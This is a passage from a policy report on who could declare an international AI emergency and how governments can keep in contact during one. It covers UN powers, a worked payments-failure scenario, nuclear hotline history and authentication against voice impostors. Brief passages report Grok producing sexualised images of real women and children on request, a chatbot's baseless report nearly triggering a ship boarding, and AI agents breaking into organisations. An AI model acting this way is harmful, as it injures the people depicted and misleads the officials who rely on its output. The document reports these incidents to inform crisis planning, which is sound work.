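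Warning the others is an easy decision. Suppose an unnecessary warning costs each country 1 million in staff time, while a timely one in a real emergency has a net benefit of 40 million. A warning is then worthwhile if the probability of a real emergency is above 1 / (1 + 40), or about 2.4%. If the probability is 30%, the expected gain for each country is 0.30 × 40 million minus 0.70 × 1 million, which is 11.3 million, or about 124 million for all eleven.

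No treaty requires this message and no agency exists to pass it on, so the officer sends it to the eleven central banks one at a time. Eight reply that they are checking. The other three won't ask their banks to disconnect a foreign supplier on one official's word, and ask whether anyone has declared an international emergency.

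## Who could declare an international AI emergency

Nobody has the authority to declare an international AI emergency. Some officials could declare something close to one if AI caused a kind of harm they already deal with. For instance, if a criminal used an AI model to design a virus and it caused an outbreak, WHO's Director-General could declare a health emergency. No official has an equivalent power over failures of card payments, power grids or cloud services. The nearest substitute is at the United Nations, where the Security Council can call almost any situation a threat to peace and the Secretary-General can make the Council meet.

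### What the Security Council can do

Article 39 of the UN Charter lets the UN Security Council determine that a situation is a "threat to the peace", a phrase the Charter doesn't define. The Council can then give orders that every UN member must carry out. Under Article 41, these can include interrupting "telegraphic, radio, and other means of communication", which could arguably cover cutting off a data centre. No other international body could legally require a government to make one of its companies switch off a model.

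On 18 September 2014, the UN Security Council unanimously determined that the Ebola outbreak was a threat to international peace and security, 41 days after WHO had declared a health emergency. The Council didn't adopt its first resolution on COVID-19 until 1 July 2020, five months after WHO's declaration. The delay was largely because the United States and China couldn't agree on whether the text should mention WHO.

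A UN Security Council resolution needs nine votes, and any of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can veto it. Most leading AI developers are American or Chinese, so the government with the most to lose from a declaration could usually block it. That government might abstain if the text didn't blame its company, but diplomats would need time to negotiate the wording.

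### What the Secretary-General can do

The UN Secretary-General can't declare an emergency but can force the Security Council to discuss one. Article 99 of the UN Charter lets the Secretary-General bring to the Council any matter that may threaten peace, and the Council's rules then require its president to call a meeting (Sievers and Daws 2026, *As Secretary-General candidates are encouraged to act under Article 99*). The Council can meet very quickly. On 13 July 1960, Dag Hammarskjöld requested a meeting on the Congo for 8:30 that evening, and the Council met the same day. In 1979, the Council met two days after Kurt Waldheim wrote about the American hostages in Iran.

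Secretaries-General seldom explicitly cite Article 99. JURIST's *Article 99 of the UN Charter* (2024) counts António Guterres's letter about Gaza in December 2023 as only the fourth explicit use, and the first since 1989. Secretaries-General often raise a danger without citing the article, and according to Sievers and Daws, counts that include these cases run to more than a hundred. In 1976 Waldheim warned the Council about Lebanon's civil war without mentioning Article 99, but the Council held no formal meeting on Lebanon for the rest of the year. A Secretary-General who wanted an urgent meeting about an AI system would do better to cite the article by number.

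Even if the Security Council meets, it may not agree to act. Two days after Guterres's letter about Gaza, the United States vetoed a resolution demanding a ceasefire. In an AI emergency, the Secretary-General would also have little evidence to give the Council, because the UN has no team that could examine a supplier's logs overnight.

### The Emergency Platform that governments declined

In March 2023, UN Secretary-General António Guterres proposed that the General Assembly give the Secretary-General standing authority to convene an "Emergency Platform" during a complex global shock. His policy brief, *Strengthening the International Response to Complex Global Shocks* (United Nations, 2023), defines such a shock as an event that severely disrupts life for a significant proportion of the world's population and has secondary effects across several sectors. Its list of possible shocks includes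 large-scale disruption in cyberspace but doesn't name AI.

The platform would have been a set of procedures, with no permanent office. Before activating it, the Secretary-General would consult the president of the General Assembly, the relevant national authorities and UN agencies, and, where appropriate, the president of the Security Council. None of them would have a veto. The decision would depend on how severe, widespread and complex the crisis was, and on whether an existing agency could handle it alone. Governments, development banks, companies and experts would then meet and make specific commitments, supported by staff that agencies had agreed in advance to lend.

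This design would have suited a very large AI emergency fairly well. It would have been less useful early in an emergency, because a payments failure in three countries, for example, is unlikely to affect a significant proportion of humanity. The platform also would have had no power to give orders.

Even so, governments were wary of it. A draft of the Pact for the Future, which UN members adopted in September 2024, still asked for emergency protocols less than two weeks before the summit. A critical blog post, *UN Secretary-General is asking for authority to call a global emergency* (2024), warned that the Secretary-General would be able to declare emergencies "at will". The adopted text is much weaker. According to the United Nations' *Action 54(a)*, it asks the UN only to "consider approaches" to a stronger response, "within existing authorities" and in consultation with member states.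 Guterres described the pact more favourably, saying that it included measures to "mount an immediate and co-ordinated response" to such shocks, according to the Irish Examiner's *UN General Assembly approves Pact for the Future*.

By mid-2025 UN staff had set up an internal task team and written a short paper, and they planned to consult governments late that year. None of these steps gives the Secretary-General a new power. If governments wouldn't let the Secretary-General convene a meeting without asking them first, they will probably be at least as reluctant to let the Secretary-General declare an AI emergency.

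The Pact's digital annex did lead to two new UN bodies for AI. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts, who assess research and publish a yearly report. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a yearly meeting of governments and other interested groups. According to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026), Guterres told the Security Council on 24 November 2026 that the panel gives all countries "the same evidence to work from" and the dialogue gives each a voice. Both could help governments agree on definitions and severity levels before an emergency. Neither has a mandate to investigate an incident within hours or to declare an emergency.

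### Grok and the cost of separate responses

In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to undress women in photographs. Grok produced the images, including some of children, and posted many of them publicly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok made about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days.

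The victims were in many countries, but each government responded under its own law:

- On 2 January 2026 India's IT ministry gave X 72 hours to report what it had done about the images.
- On 8 January the European Commission ordered X to keep its documents about Grok. It opened a formal investigation on 26 January.
- On 10 January Indonesia blocked Grok, and Malaysia followed a day later.
- On 12 January the British regulator Ofcom opened an investigation.
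- On 14 January California's attorney general opened another.

X first limited some image requests to paying customers. On 14 January it announced that Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people into revealing clothing. It also said it would block users from generating such pictures, but only in places where they were illegal.

Acting separately allowed Indonesia to block Grok without waiting for anyone's agreement, and the combined pressure seems to have worked in the end. But the first national block came about two weeks after the images began to spread, and each regulator had to ask the company for much the same information. The harm was unusually easy to see because Grok was posting the images in public. Regulators responding separately to a hidden fault in banking software would take longer to discover that they were all investigating the same fault.

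### Five candidates and the default

The first candidate is the coordinator Truby proposes within the UN. *The World Is Not Ready for an AI Emergency*, Global Biz Outlook's restatement of his essay, favours the UN because it includes countries without an advanced AI industry, avoids competing coalitions and would make extraordinary measures more legitimate. According to the Centre for International Law, NUS, Truby's second essay calls for a single authorised channel for communication and containment.

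Another candidate is a network of national AI institutes, which would start with technical knowledge. Ten governments and blocs, including the United States, the United Kingdom, the EU and Japan, founded one in 2024. China isn't a member. The network is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and it works on methods of testing models. It has no authority to respond to emergencies.

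The table compares these two candidates with three others and with having nobody in charge. The entries are judgements, and those for the UN coordinator and the institutes apply only if governments give these bodies a mandate they don't have now.

| Who declares | Speed | Access to technical evidence | Legitimacy | Exposure to a veto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN coordinator | Hours | Poor; depends on governments and companies | High, since almost every country belongs to the UN | None over the decision, but governments must first agree to create the post |
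| Security Council | Same day for a meeting, days to months for a decision | Poor; depends on what members share | Strongest in law, though many countries resent the veto | Five permanent members |
| Network of AI institutes | Hours, if staff are on call day and night | Good; some institutes already test unreleased models | Moderate; expert, but with few members | No formal veto, but each institute answers to its own government |
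| G7 or G20 | About a day for a call between leaders, weeks for a summit | Moderate, through members' own agencies | Moderate for the G20, lower for the G7 | Any member, because both groups work by consensus |
| United States and China together | Hours, if they are willing to talk | Good; most leading developers are in one or the other | Low in other countries | Either government |
| Default: a company or one state announces it first | Minutes to months | Good for the developer, poor for most states | Low | None |

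The last column matters more as a group gets larger. If each member independently has a 10% chance of blocking a declaration, the chance that nobody blocks it is 0.9 raised to the power of the number of members. That is 81% for the United States and China, 59% for the Security Council's permanent members, 48% for the G7 and 11% for the G20's 21 members.

Governments influence one another, though, and the company's home government is the most likely to block a declaration. If that government alone has a 50% chance of blocking, the chance that nobody on the Security Council blocks falls from 59% to about 33%. For the United States and China, it falls to 45%. Choosing a smaller group therefore helps less than it seems to, and choosing someone whom the home government can't overrule would help more.

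The United States and China would be in the best position to stop a dangerous model. They have taken some first steps towards warning each other about incidents, but a mutual warning wouldn't tell a third country what to do. There is some support for going further. In September 2024, several prominent Chinese experts, including the computer scientist Andrew Yao, joined foreign colleagues in asking governments to build institutions for AI "emergency preparedness", according to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk*. An essay on an MIT website argues that the United States should hold talks with China and later widen them to the G20 or even the whole UN. It suggests starting with informal meetings between academics and engineers.

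In July 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, proposed a forum led by the United States. Others would rather begin with all countries. *We can't wait for an AI crisis before taking action* (Chesterman and Hall, 2026) calls for an international AI agency. According to the version on Singapore Law Watch, the agency would support common standards for incident reporting, provide a trusted forum for information about the most advanced models, and build on the institutes' network. It would not license every model. Such an agency could eventually house someone with the power to declare an emergency, though this isn't one of its listed tasks.

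For now, the default applies, as it did when Hugging Face announced its break-in before OpenAI came forward. A company that announces its own failure risks lawsuits and lost customers. A government may lack the evidence to persuade others, and a rival may assume its motives are political. But the default is the only option in the table that needs no agreement, so any new system should leave companies and individual countries free to raise an alarm themselves.

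No candidate does well in every column, which suggests dividing the work. The institutes could state what they know and how confident they are. A UN official could then declare the emergency, using that statement and a threshold that governments had agreed on beforehand. The Security Council would be needed only to force a government to act. This arrangement is weakest at the handover from the institutes to the UN official, where a government that wanted delay could dispute the evidence. A deadline would limit the delay. For example, the official might have to decide within two hours, even if some institutes had not replied.

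### Whether agreement has to wait for a crisis

All of these designs require governments to agree, and many experts doubt that they will do so in time. Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) make the fullest case for that view in the Chatham House paper *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*. They think rapid progress may become possible only after an AI crisis has made inaction too damaging.

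Their argument starts with incentives. The United States sees no reason to limit its industry through a treaty when it could regulate at home. China won't accept inspections that give outsiders access to confidential model weights. Smaller powers want access to the technology and worry that strict rules would cost them investment. International bodies have little power to enforce rules, and public agencies have far less money than the firms they would supervise. Britain gave its AI institute £100 million over two years, which the authors say is less than major private labs spend in a week.

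A crisis could change this by making leaders feel that they share a danger, and by temporarily weakening those who would normally block a decision. The authors examine three cases:

- **The financial crisis of 2007–08.** All the major economies suffered at once and officials understood how the trouble was spreading. The G20 became a forum for heads of government, and governments created the Financial Stability Board to coordinate regulators. Poorer countries had little say in the new rules.
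- **WannaCry, May 2017.** This malicious program locked more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day and cost Britain's health service £92 million. Some hospital trusts shut down their own systems because central advice came too late. Britain reorganised its response to cyberattacks, but little changed internationally, since no institution had jurisdiction or a prepared procedure.
- **COVID-19.** The danger was enormous and shared, yet countries mostly acted alone. Disputes over the virus's origin and over whom to blame undermined cooperation, and WHO couldn't enforce anything.

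From these cases, Wilkinson and colleagues conclude that a crisis is most likely to produce lasting agreement if its cause is clear, it harms all the major powers about equally, and it strikes a field that already has respected experts and working institutions. By these criteria, a payments failure is among the AI crises more likely to produce lasting agreement, because central bankers know each other and have dealt with shared shocks before. However, its cause would be unclear, and the damage might fall on only a few countries.

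Their main advice is to prepare documents and people now. Diplomats could draft an "off-the-shelf" treaty that sets out its purpose, main duties and vocabulary, with separate modules for different kinds of crisis. They could leave the hardest questions, such as enforcement, until governments were ready to bring the treaty into force. The paper cites an American-led proposal to phase down HFCs, a group of gases used in refrigeration, which was drafted years before governments agreed on the Kigali Amendment in 2016.

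They also suggest that the Financial Stability Board could extend its existing crisis arrangements to shocks involving AI. They want AI institutes to have formal duties in a crisis, with the money and political access to carry them out, and they want cross-border teams that could diagnose an incident together. Allied countries would probably form the first teams because they already share intelligence, but that would leave China outside the group that decides what happened.

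### When warnings have led to agreements

An analysis in the newsletter theoptionspace casts more doubt on what a crisis would achieve. It compares several "warning shots", events that alert people to a greater danger, and finds that severity alone is a poor predictor of how governments respond.

| Event | What followed internationally |
|---|---|
| Three Mile Island nuclear accident, 1979 | No treaty; voluntary safety reviews |
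| Chernobyl nuclear accident, 1986 | Two binding conventions within five months |
| Discovery of the Antarctic ozone hole, 1985 | The Montreal Protocol in 1987, 13 years after scientists first warned of ozone loss |
| Fukushima nuclear accident, 2011 | A non-binding action plan |
| COVID-19 pandemic | A pandemic agreement after more than three years of talks, without the United States |

Chernobyl and Fukushima received the same top severity rating but led to different results. The analysis identifies five conditions that favour agreement: an institution that can bring countries together, a clear cause, harm that crosses borders, governments whose interests align, and a ready solution. When the Chernobyl accident happened, the IAEA already had lawyers and nuclear experts, and the Soviet Union was a member. Before the Montreal Protocol, the chemical company DuPont had developed profitable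 substitutes for the gases that damaged the ozone layer, so it stopped opposing regulation.

AI currently meets few of these conditions. Investigators may struggle to tell whether a failure came from the model, the way a customer used it or an attacker. No agency combines technical expertise with the diplomatic standing of the IAEA. The incidents of 2026 are consistent with this. AI agents broke into organisations in several countries, and governments held many meetings but signed no binding treaty. But the damage was small, so these incidents are weak evidence of what would follow a serious disaster.

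The two studies mostly agree. Both find that crises favour people who have prepared, but they differ on how much hope to put in the crisis itself. The historical evidence on this point is thin. Both studies use a handful of famous cases, and theoptionspace describes its conditions as a "rough map". It also points out that countries agreed on the Antarctic Treaty and the Outer Space Treaty before any major disaster, so waiting for one isn't always necessary.

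None of the agreements in the table gave anyone the power to declare an emergency. Chernobyl led to a duty to notify other countries, which is a much smaller concession than accepting someone else's decision. The best precedent for such a power came after the 2003 SARS outbreak, when governments authorised WHO's Director-General to declare health emergencies. That took two years, even though WHO had existed for more than half a century. If AI follows the same pattern, governments could agree to warn each other within months of a crisis, but would need years to agree on who can declare an emergency.

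### What governments were offering in late 2026

The Security Council discussed AI on 23 September 2026, at a meeting that France convened. Altman and Anthropic's Dario Amodei asked governments for safeguards. Amodei wanted common standards for testing, loss of control and misuse, as Borenstein and Peltz (2026) report in *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council that it could*. The British foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, agreed with the companies that they couldn't be left to prevent a disaster alone.

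The United States disagreed. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that worries about control were no reason to pause AI or "to constrain it with new global governance structure". His position makes an early mandate for a UN coordinator very unlikely, at least for one with any power over American companies. Governments might still share warnings, which would need no new organisation.

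Two months later, on 23 November, Guterres asked countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight. Speaking at a summit in Barbados, he also called for more openness about serious incidents and near misses, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026) reports that he suggested starting with agreed safety measures, testing and basic requirements for oversight. Openness about incidents would give whoever declares an emergency better evidence, but he didn't specify who that would be. His term ends on 31 December, so his successor will have to persuade governments.

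Britain plans to use its presidency of the G20 in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact". The UK Prime Minister's Office said on 30 November that the compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI. The G20 is a better place than the G7 to agree on what counts as a serious incident because it includes both the United States and China. A duty to disclose incidents would establish who must report them, but members would still need to settle whose judgement the others must accept. The G20 is badly suited to making that judgement itself during a crisis because it needs consensus to act.

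The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which six countries and ten companies signed on 9 November, is the closest thing to a working alert system. Its signatories promised to share alerts about serious incidents. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), the text sets no deadlines and no common limits on risk. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed, but Google, Meta, the United States and China did not. An alert could therefore reach France and Canada without reaching the government best placed to stop the model involved. The signatories could easily improve the agreement by setting a deadline in hours for sharing alerts and agreeing which office receives them.

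### The payments scenario: two possible answers at hour 3

In the invented example, three central banks still want to know whether anyone has declared an international emergency before they act on the duty officer's warning. The table shows the next ten hours under two designs. The first uses the Security Council's existing powers. The second assumes that governments have authorized AI institutes to declare a provisional emergency if any two agree.

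| Hour | Security Council | Network of AI institutes |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | The central bank asks its foreign ministry to contact the UN | The duty officer calls the national institute, which alerts the American institute and the EU's AI Office |
| 4 | The Secretary-General reads a two-page summary and writes to the Council under Article 99 | The supplier sends its logs to all three, under an agreement it signed in advance |
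| 5 | Ambassadors ask their governments for instructions | Two of the three find the same faulty change in every affected country and declare a provisional emergency for 24 hours |
| 6 | Diplomats begin drafting a resolution | The three hesitant central banks tell their banks to disconnect the agent |
| 8 | The Council meets, and the United States objects to naming an American company | The institutes send technical details to the supplier's other customers |
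| 13 | The Council adopts a text that urges cooperation but orders nothing | Engineers review new evidence before deciding whether to extend the declaration |

A same-day resolution is very fast for the Council but still too late for the three hesitant countries. In the earlier estimates, a timely warning had a net benefit of 40 million for each country if the emergency was real. Suppose that benefit shrinks by 4 million with each hour of delay after hour 3, so that nothing remains after ten hours of delay. With a 30% chance of a real emergency, the three countries' combined expected loss is 36 million if they wait for the Council (0.30 × 40 million × 3) and 10.8 million with the institutes' three-hour delay (0.30 × 12 million × 3).

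The institutes' advantage depends on the supplier handing over its logs to foreign officials within the hour and the American government not ordering it to stop sharing them. The two-institute rule offers some protection, because the British and EU institutes could declare an emergency without the American one. But they would need evidence, and if the supplier refused to share its logs, they would have only the banks' records.

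The institutes also can't command anyone. The three central banks act at hour 6 because experts they trust have checked the officer's claim, and a confidential message might have persuaded them just as well. A public declaration could frighten depositors into withdrawing cash. In a case like this, the institutes should probably confirm the warning privately and declare an emergency publicly only if people outside the banks need to act.

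Neither design is available to the duty officer, who tells the three central banks that nobody has the authority to declare an emergency. One bank decides to disconnect the agent anyway. The other two will act only if their own finance ministries approve, and the officer has no phone number for anyone at either ministry.

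## Keeping governments in contact when normal lines fail

On 25 September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up an *incident channel*, a direct line between governments reserved for warnings and questions about AI incidents. Most governments have no such line. In an AI emergency they would try to reach each other through the phones, email and messaging apps they use every day. An intruder or a network failure could make any of these unusable.

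### The US–China incident channel

The two governments announced the channel in separate texts at the end of President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington. The White House published *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) late on Friday night, and the Chinese government published its own text on Saturday. The table compares their passages on AI, as quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

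| | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the technology | "Super Intelligence (SI)" | "AI" |
| Regular talks | The countries "established" a dialogue on risks and benefits | The countries agreed on "the establishment" of one |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incident channel | An agreement to establish one for "SI incidents" | An agreement to establish one for "AI incidents" |

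President Trump prefers to call AI "super intelligence," so the two texts probably cover the same events. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that, according to the White House, both sides had agreed to use the new term. But Chinese officials kept using "AI," as did state media in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). Researchers generally use "superintelligence" for AI far more capable than people, which would exclude a faulty payments agent. The staff on the line will need one definition that both governments accept.

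US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who worked on the channel in talks before the summit, later described it as a direct way for either government to notify the other quickly of a serious incident involving its own models. A channel limited to such notices would be too narrow, because the affected country's government may notice an incident before the developer's government does and would want to use the line to ask questions.

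EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* reported on 17 November that public statements still didn't specify what counts as a reportable incident, who would staff the line or what either side should do after an alert. It cites Christopher LaRoche's warning in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that without shared criteria, one government could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

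Some of these gaps may reflect disagreement. Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), a commentary on a Chinese business news site, says the channel is still a concept and that China hadn't clearly named an office to receive the calls. It also reports a dispute over who decides that an incident seriously threatens national security, in which China wants equal treatment and doesn't want the United States to set the threshold alone.

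The same commentary retells a CNN report about a near miss in the spring of 2026, during the war between the United States and Iran. An American military analyst used an AI chatbot to study a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East, and the chatbot produced a report that the ship was carrying parts for nuclear weapons to Iran. Aircraft were already in the air for a boarding operation when a senior analyst reread the report and found it baseless. CNN published the story on 18 September, and Bessent met China's Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York two days later. Huxiu infers from this timing that the near miss led to the channel.

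The dates suggest a connection, but neither government has confirmed it. An incident channel might not have helped, because officers who believed the report would probably not have phoned Beijing to ask about a ship they planned to board. The line would have been more useful afterwards, to explain a mistaken boarding before China responded to it. Such a call might not belong on the AI line, because the two countries also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their militaries, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). Somebody will have to decide which line covers a military incident that involves AI.

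The dialogue due in November could have settled these questions. Huxiu expected it to take place in Shenzhen, where Asia-Pacific leaders were meeting on 18 and 19 November, but the governments had not announced a date by the day before that summit. They do not appear to have published any result, or confirmed that the dialogue took place, by early December. Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, has pointed out that China had not publicly set out a clear agenda for the talks, so the United States shaped many of the proposed items.

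Britain may want its own crisis hotline with China. Blaise Metreweli, who heads the British foreign intelligence service MI6, spoke about AI at the Doha Forum in Qatar on 5 December 2026. She warned that hostile acts short of war, which no norms govern, make misunderstanding and escalation more likely, and that increasingly autonomous tools add to the danger (Metreweli, 2026, *Speech by Blaise Metreweli, Chief of SIS, 5 December 2026*). On China, she said that "we can agree on crisis hotlines and incident reporting" (Lin, 2026, *UK spy chief seeks AI crisis hotlines with China*).

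Metreweli also praised the "quiet channels" through which her service listens to adversaries. Intelligence services often keep talking when diplomats have stopped, so they could carry a warning if other lines failed. They are a poor main line because the recipient would suspect them of collecting information.

### What made the Washington–Moscow line work

The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 led to the best-known hotline, between Washington and Moscow. During the crisis, the American government needed nearly 12 hours to receive and decode one long message from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. Soviet diplomats in Washington sent their reports home by commercial telegram, which a messenger collected by bicycle. The two governments signed an agreement on a direct line in June 1963 and opened it on 30 August.

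The hotline between Washington and Moscow carried text, although films usually show a red telephone. Each government typed its messages in its own language, and the recipient translated them. Officials worried that leaders speaking by phone would misunderstand each other or answer in anger. Written messages gave leaders time to consult and left an exact record. Text suits AI incidents even better, because a warning is likely to contain supplier names, times and software versions, which people easily mishear, and because anyone with a short recording of an official can now imitate that official's voice.

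The main cable ran from Washington through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki to Moscow, with a separate radio link through Tangier in Morocco. The governments needed both, because a Danish bulldozer driver once cut the cable near Copenhagen and a Finnish farmer once ploughed through it. In the 1970s the United States and the Soviet Union added two satellite links, one over a Western system and one over a Soviet one, so that no single failure would cut them off.

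Operators tested the line every hour. The Americans sent passages from Shakespeare and Mark Twain, and the Soviets from Chekhov. These were sensible choices because nobody could mistake them for a threat.

The two governments first made serious use of the line during the Arab–Israeli war of June 1967, when they exchanged about 20 messages. On 8 June, Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the USS *Liberty*, and the US Navy sent aircraft towards it. President Lyndon Johnson used the line to tell Moscow that the aircraft were going to help the ship. Soviet commanders might otherwise have concluded that the United States was joining the war.

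That week also showed that a hotline needs someone at each end who can answer, or who at least knows whom to contact. Robert McNamara, then the US defence secretary, later recalled that a duty officer had called him to ask what to do with the first Soviet message. The line had been open for nearly four years, but McNamara hadn't known that it ended in the Pentagon, and he had to have it extended to the White House.

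In 1987 the two governments agreed to open Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, one in each capital, whose staff exchange notices in fixed formats at any hour. Most notices are routine, such as a warning before a missile test. Under New START, a treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, the two sides exchanged more than 25,000 notices between 2011 and early 2023, about six a day. With that much traffic, staff quickly discover a broken link or an outdated contact.

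In 2013 the United States and Russia extended the centres' work to cyber incidents. In October 2016 the Obama administration used this arrangement to warn Russia against interfering in the American election. Russia received the warning, but a hotline cannot ensure that the recipient complies.

The risk reduction centres are a better model for AI than a line between presidents. Most AI incidents will be too small or too technical for a head of government, and a line that carries only catastrophic news would go unused for years. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026), which discusses the planned US–China line, is subtitled "Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking". The two countries could build that habit by exchanging short weekly notices about minor incidents. Duty officers should be able to confirm receipt and ask a company to preserve its logs without a minister's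 approval, which would be needed only for steps that commit the country.

### Calls that nobody answered

On 1 April 2001, a Chinese fighter jet collided with an American surveillance plane near the island of Hainan. The Chinese pilot died. The American plane made an emergency landing on the island, and China held its 24 crew members for 11 days. The two countries' leaders had had a hotline since 1998, yet for about 12 hours senior Chinese officials did not take American officials' calls.

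Something similar happened on 4 February 2023, when the United States shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the country. Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin immediately asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart, Wei Fenghe. China declined, and its defence ministry later said the American action had not created a proper atmosphere for talks.

The equipment worked in both cases. Chinese officials may not feel free to speak until the leadership has settled on a position, and refusing a call is also a form of protest. Some Chinese analysts compare crisis lines to a seat belt that encourages a driver to speed. They think the United States should keep its ships and aircraft away from China's coast, and that a hotline makes it safer for them to stay.

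Governments could easily stop using the AI channel for similar reasons. The September summit that produced the channel extended a trade truce by only two months, ABC News reports, and a government angry about tariffs may stop answering. However, three days after the summit, China's foreign ministry said it was willing to keep communicating with the United States through the AI dialogue, according to Xinhua's *米国とＡＩ政府間対話などで意思疎通維持へ 中国外交部* (2026).

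Governments can reduce the damage from an unanswered call by agreeing in advance what to do when no reply comes. They could require the duty officer on each side to acknowledge every message within ten minutes, on the understanding that an acknowledgement concedes nothing. If none came, the sender would try a second named office, and after 30 minutes would be free to warn other countries. A reluctant government could still refuse to talk, but the sender wouldn't spend hours wondering whether anyone had read the message.

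Some calls fail because nobody is at work to answer them. In February 2016, thieves broke into the computers of Bangladesh's central bank and used its credentials to send the Federal Reserve Bank of New York 35 payment orders worth nearly $1 billion. The New York Fed had questions about some of the orders, but its queries reached Dhaka during the Bangladeshi weekend. When staff in Dhaka discovered the theft on Saturday, they tried to reach the New York Fed by phone, email and fax, but it was closed for its own weekend. The thieves got away with $81 million. The New York Fed later set up a 24-hour line for the central banks that hold accounts with it.

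### Networks that include more countries

A direct line between two capitals does not help countries that have neither a hotline nor a large AI company. These countries can use several wider networks, though none was set up with AI in mind.

In May 2024 the UN opened a directory of points of contact for cyber incidents, and more than 100 countries have joined. A *point of contact* is a named office, usually staffed day and night, that receives and sends urgent messages. Each country can name a diplomatic contact and a technical one, and UN staff regularly send test messages to see who replies. Joining is voluntary, and contacts don't have to help when asked. An official could use the directory to find the right person in a foreign ministry or a cyber agency, but probably not in a finance ministry.

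The Budapest Convention, a 2001 cybercrime treaty with about 80 member countries, goes further. Article 35 requires each member to keep a contact available at all times who can give technical advice and help preserve evidence. Under Article 29, one country can ask another to have computer data preserved for at least 60 days while it prepares a formal request for the data. In an AI incident, this could prevent the routine deletion of a supplier's activity logs.

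But the network exists for criminal investigations, and there may be no crime if an AI agent breaks a payment system by mistake. Investigators could reasonably use the network while they suspect an attack, but their authority to use it becomes doubtful once the evidence points to a fault. China and Russia also have not joined the treaty. Both have signed a newer UN cybercrime convention, which includes a similar contact network and takes effect after 40 countries ratify it.

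After a disaster, relief workers often arrive with satellite phones and radios that are unlicensed or that customs officers seize. Countries that have joined the Tampere Convention of 1998 agree to lift these barriers and protect the people who bring the equipment, while the country receiving help stays in charge of the assistance. The convention's definition of a disaster includes events caused by human activity, so it could probably cover a telecommunications failure caused by AI. But the convention doesn't provide a line between governments, and shipping radios takes at least a day, so it would help more in the recovery than in the first hours.

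The easiest improvement would be for countries in the UN directory to add a contact for AI incidents. They could do this without a treaty, since the directory and its tests already exist. It would be harder to find an office with staff on duty at all hours who understand enough about AI to know which company to call.

### When a line is down

On 8 July 2022, a faulty update at Rogers, a Canadian telecommunications company, cut off more than 12 million customers. Debit card payments failed across the country, and many people couldn't call the emergency services. Rogers' engineers relied on the same network for their phones and for access to the equipment they had to repair. Some needed SIM cards from rival companies to talk to one another.

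The remedy is a *backup channel*, a way to communicate that doesn't depend on the network or accounts that may have failed. A second phone number from the same operator doesn't qualify, because the same failure could take down both numbers. Suppose each of two lines has a 5% chance of being down in a crisis. If they fail independently, the chance of losing both is 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%. If they share a network that has a 4% chance of failing, the chance of losing both is at least 4%, which is 16 times as high.

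Satellite phones and shortwave radio are good backups because they need little local infrastructure. Radio works only if both sides have trained operators and have agreed on a frequency and a time to listen. Satellite phones need charged batteries and a view of the sky. Each government also needs a printed list of the other's numbers, because an electronic list may be on the network that has failed.

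### When someone is listening

In February 2024, four German air force officers met on Webex, an ordinary conferencing service, to discuss how Ukraine might use German Taurus missiles. One officer joined from a hotel in Singapore over an insecure connection. On 1 March, the head of the Russian broadcaster RT published a 38-minute recording of the call. The officers had no sign during the call that anyone was listening, and people on a tapped line usually don't.

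Encryption protects the contents of a message if the devices at each end are secure. The operators of the Washington–Moscow line encrypted messages with paper tapes of random characters, and used each tape only once. Each government made the tapes for its own messages and sent copies through its embassy in the other capital. Neither side had to show the other its more valuable encryption methods.

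If officials have to use an open line, they can still communicate in agreed codes. For example, two central banks might hold the same printed card, on which "cedar 4" means "disconnect the supplier we discussed". A listener would learn that the banks were talking but not what they had decided. Codes cover only situations that someone foresaw, so they are best for a few simple instructions, such as moving to a safer line.

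### When the caller is an impostor

In mid-June 2025, an impostor opened an account on the messaging app Signal under the display name "Marco.Rubio@state.gov". Using AI to imitate the US Secretary of State's voice and writing style, the impostor contacted at least five people, including three foreign ministers. At least two received voice messages. The State Department warned its embassies on 3 July, and American officials said the attempts had failed and were not very sophisticated.

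Video calls are no safer. In September 2024, Senator Ben Cardin, then chair of the US Senate's foreign relations committee, joined a video call with someone who looked and sounded like Dmytro Kuleba, who had recently left office as Ukraine's foreign minister. Cardin grew suspicious when the caller asked politically charged questions, including one about firing long-range missiles into Russia, and ended the call. He might have stayed on longer if the questions had been routine.

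These cases call for *authentication*, a check that a message comes from the sender it names and that nobody has altered it. The simplest method is to call the supposed sender on a number obtained before the crisis, rather than one given in the suspicious message. The three foreign ministers could have called the State Department's operations centre, which is always staffed, and asked whether Rubio had written to them.

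If an intruder controls the phone system at the other end, they may be able to redirect a call-back, so it has to go over a different network. Officials can also confirm each other's identity, even over an open line, with a challenge list that both offices keep on paper. One official reads out a line number, the other replies with the word printed there, and both cross it out so that a listener can't reuse it.

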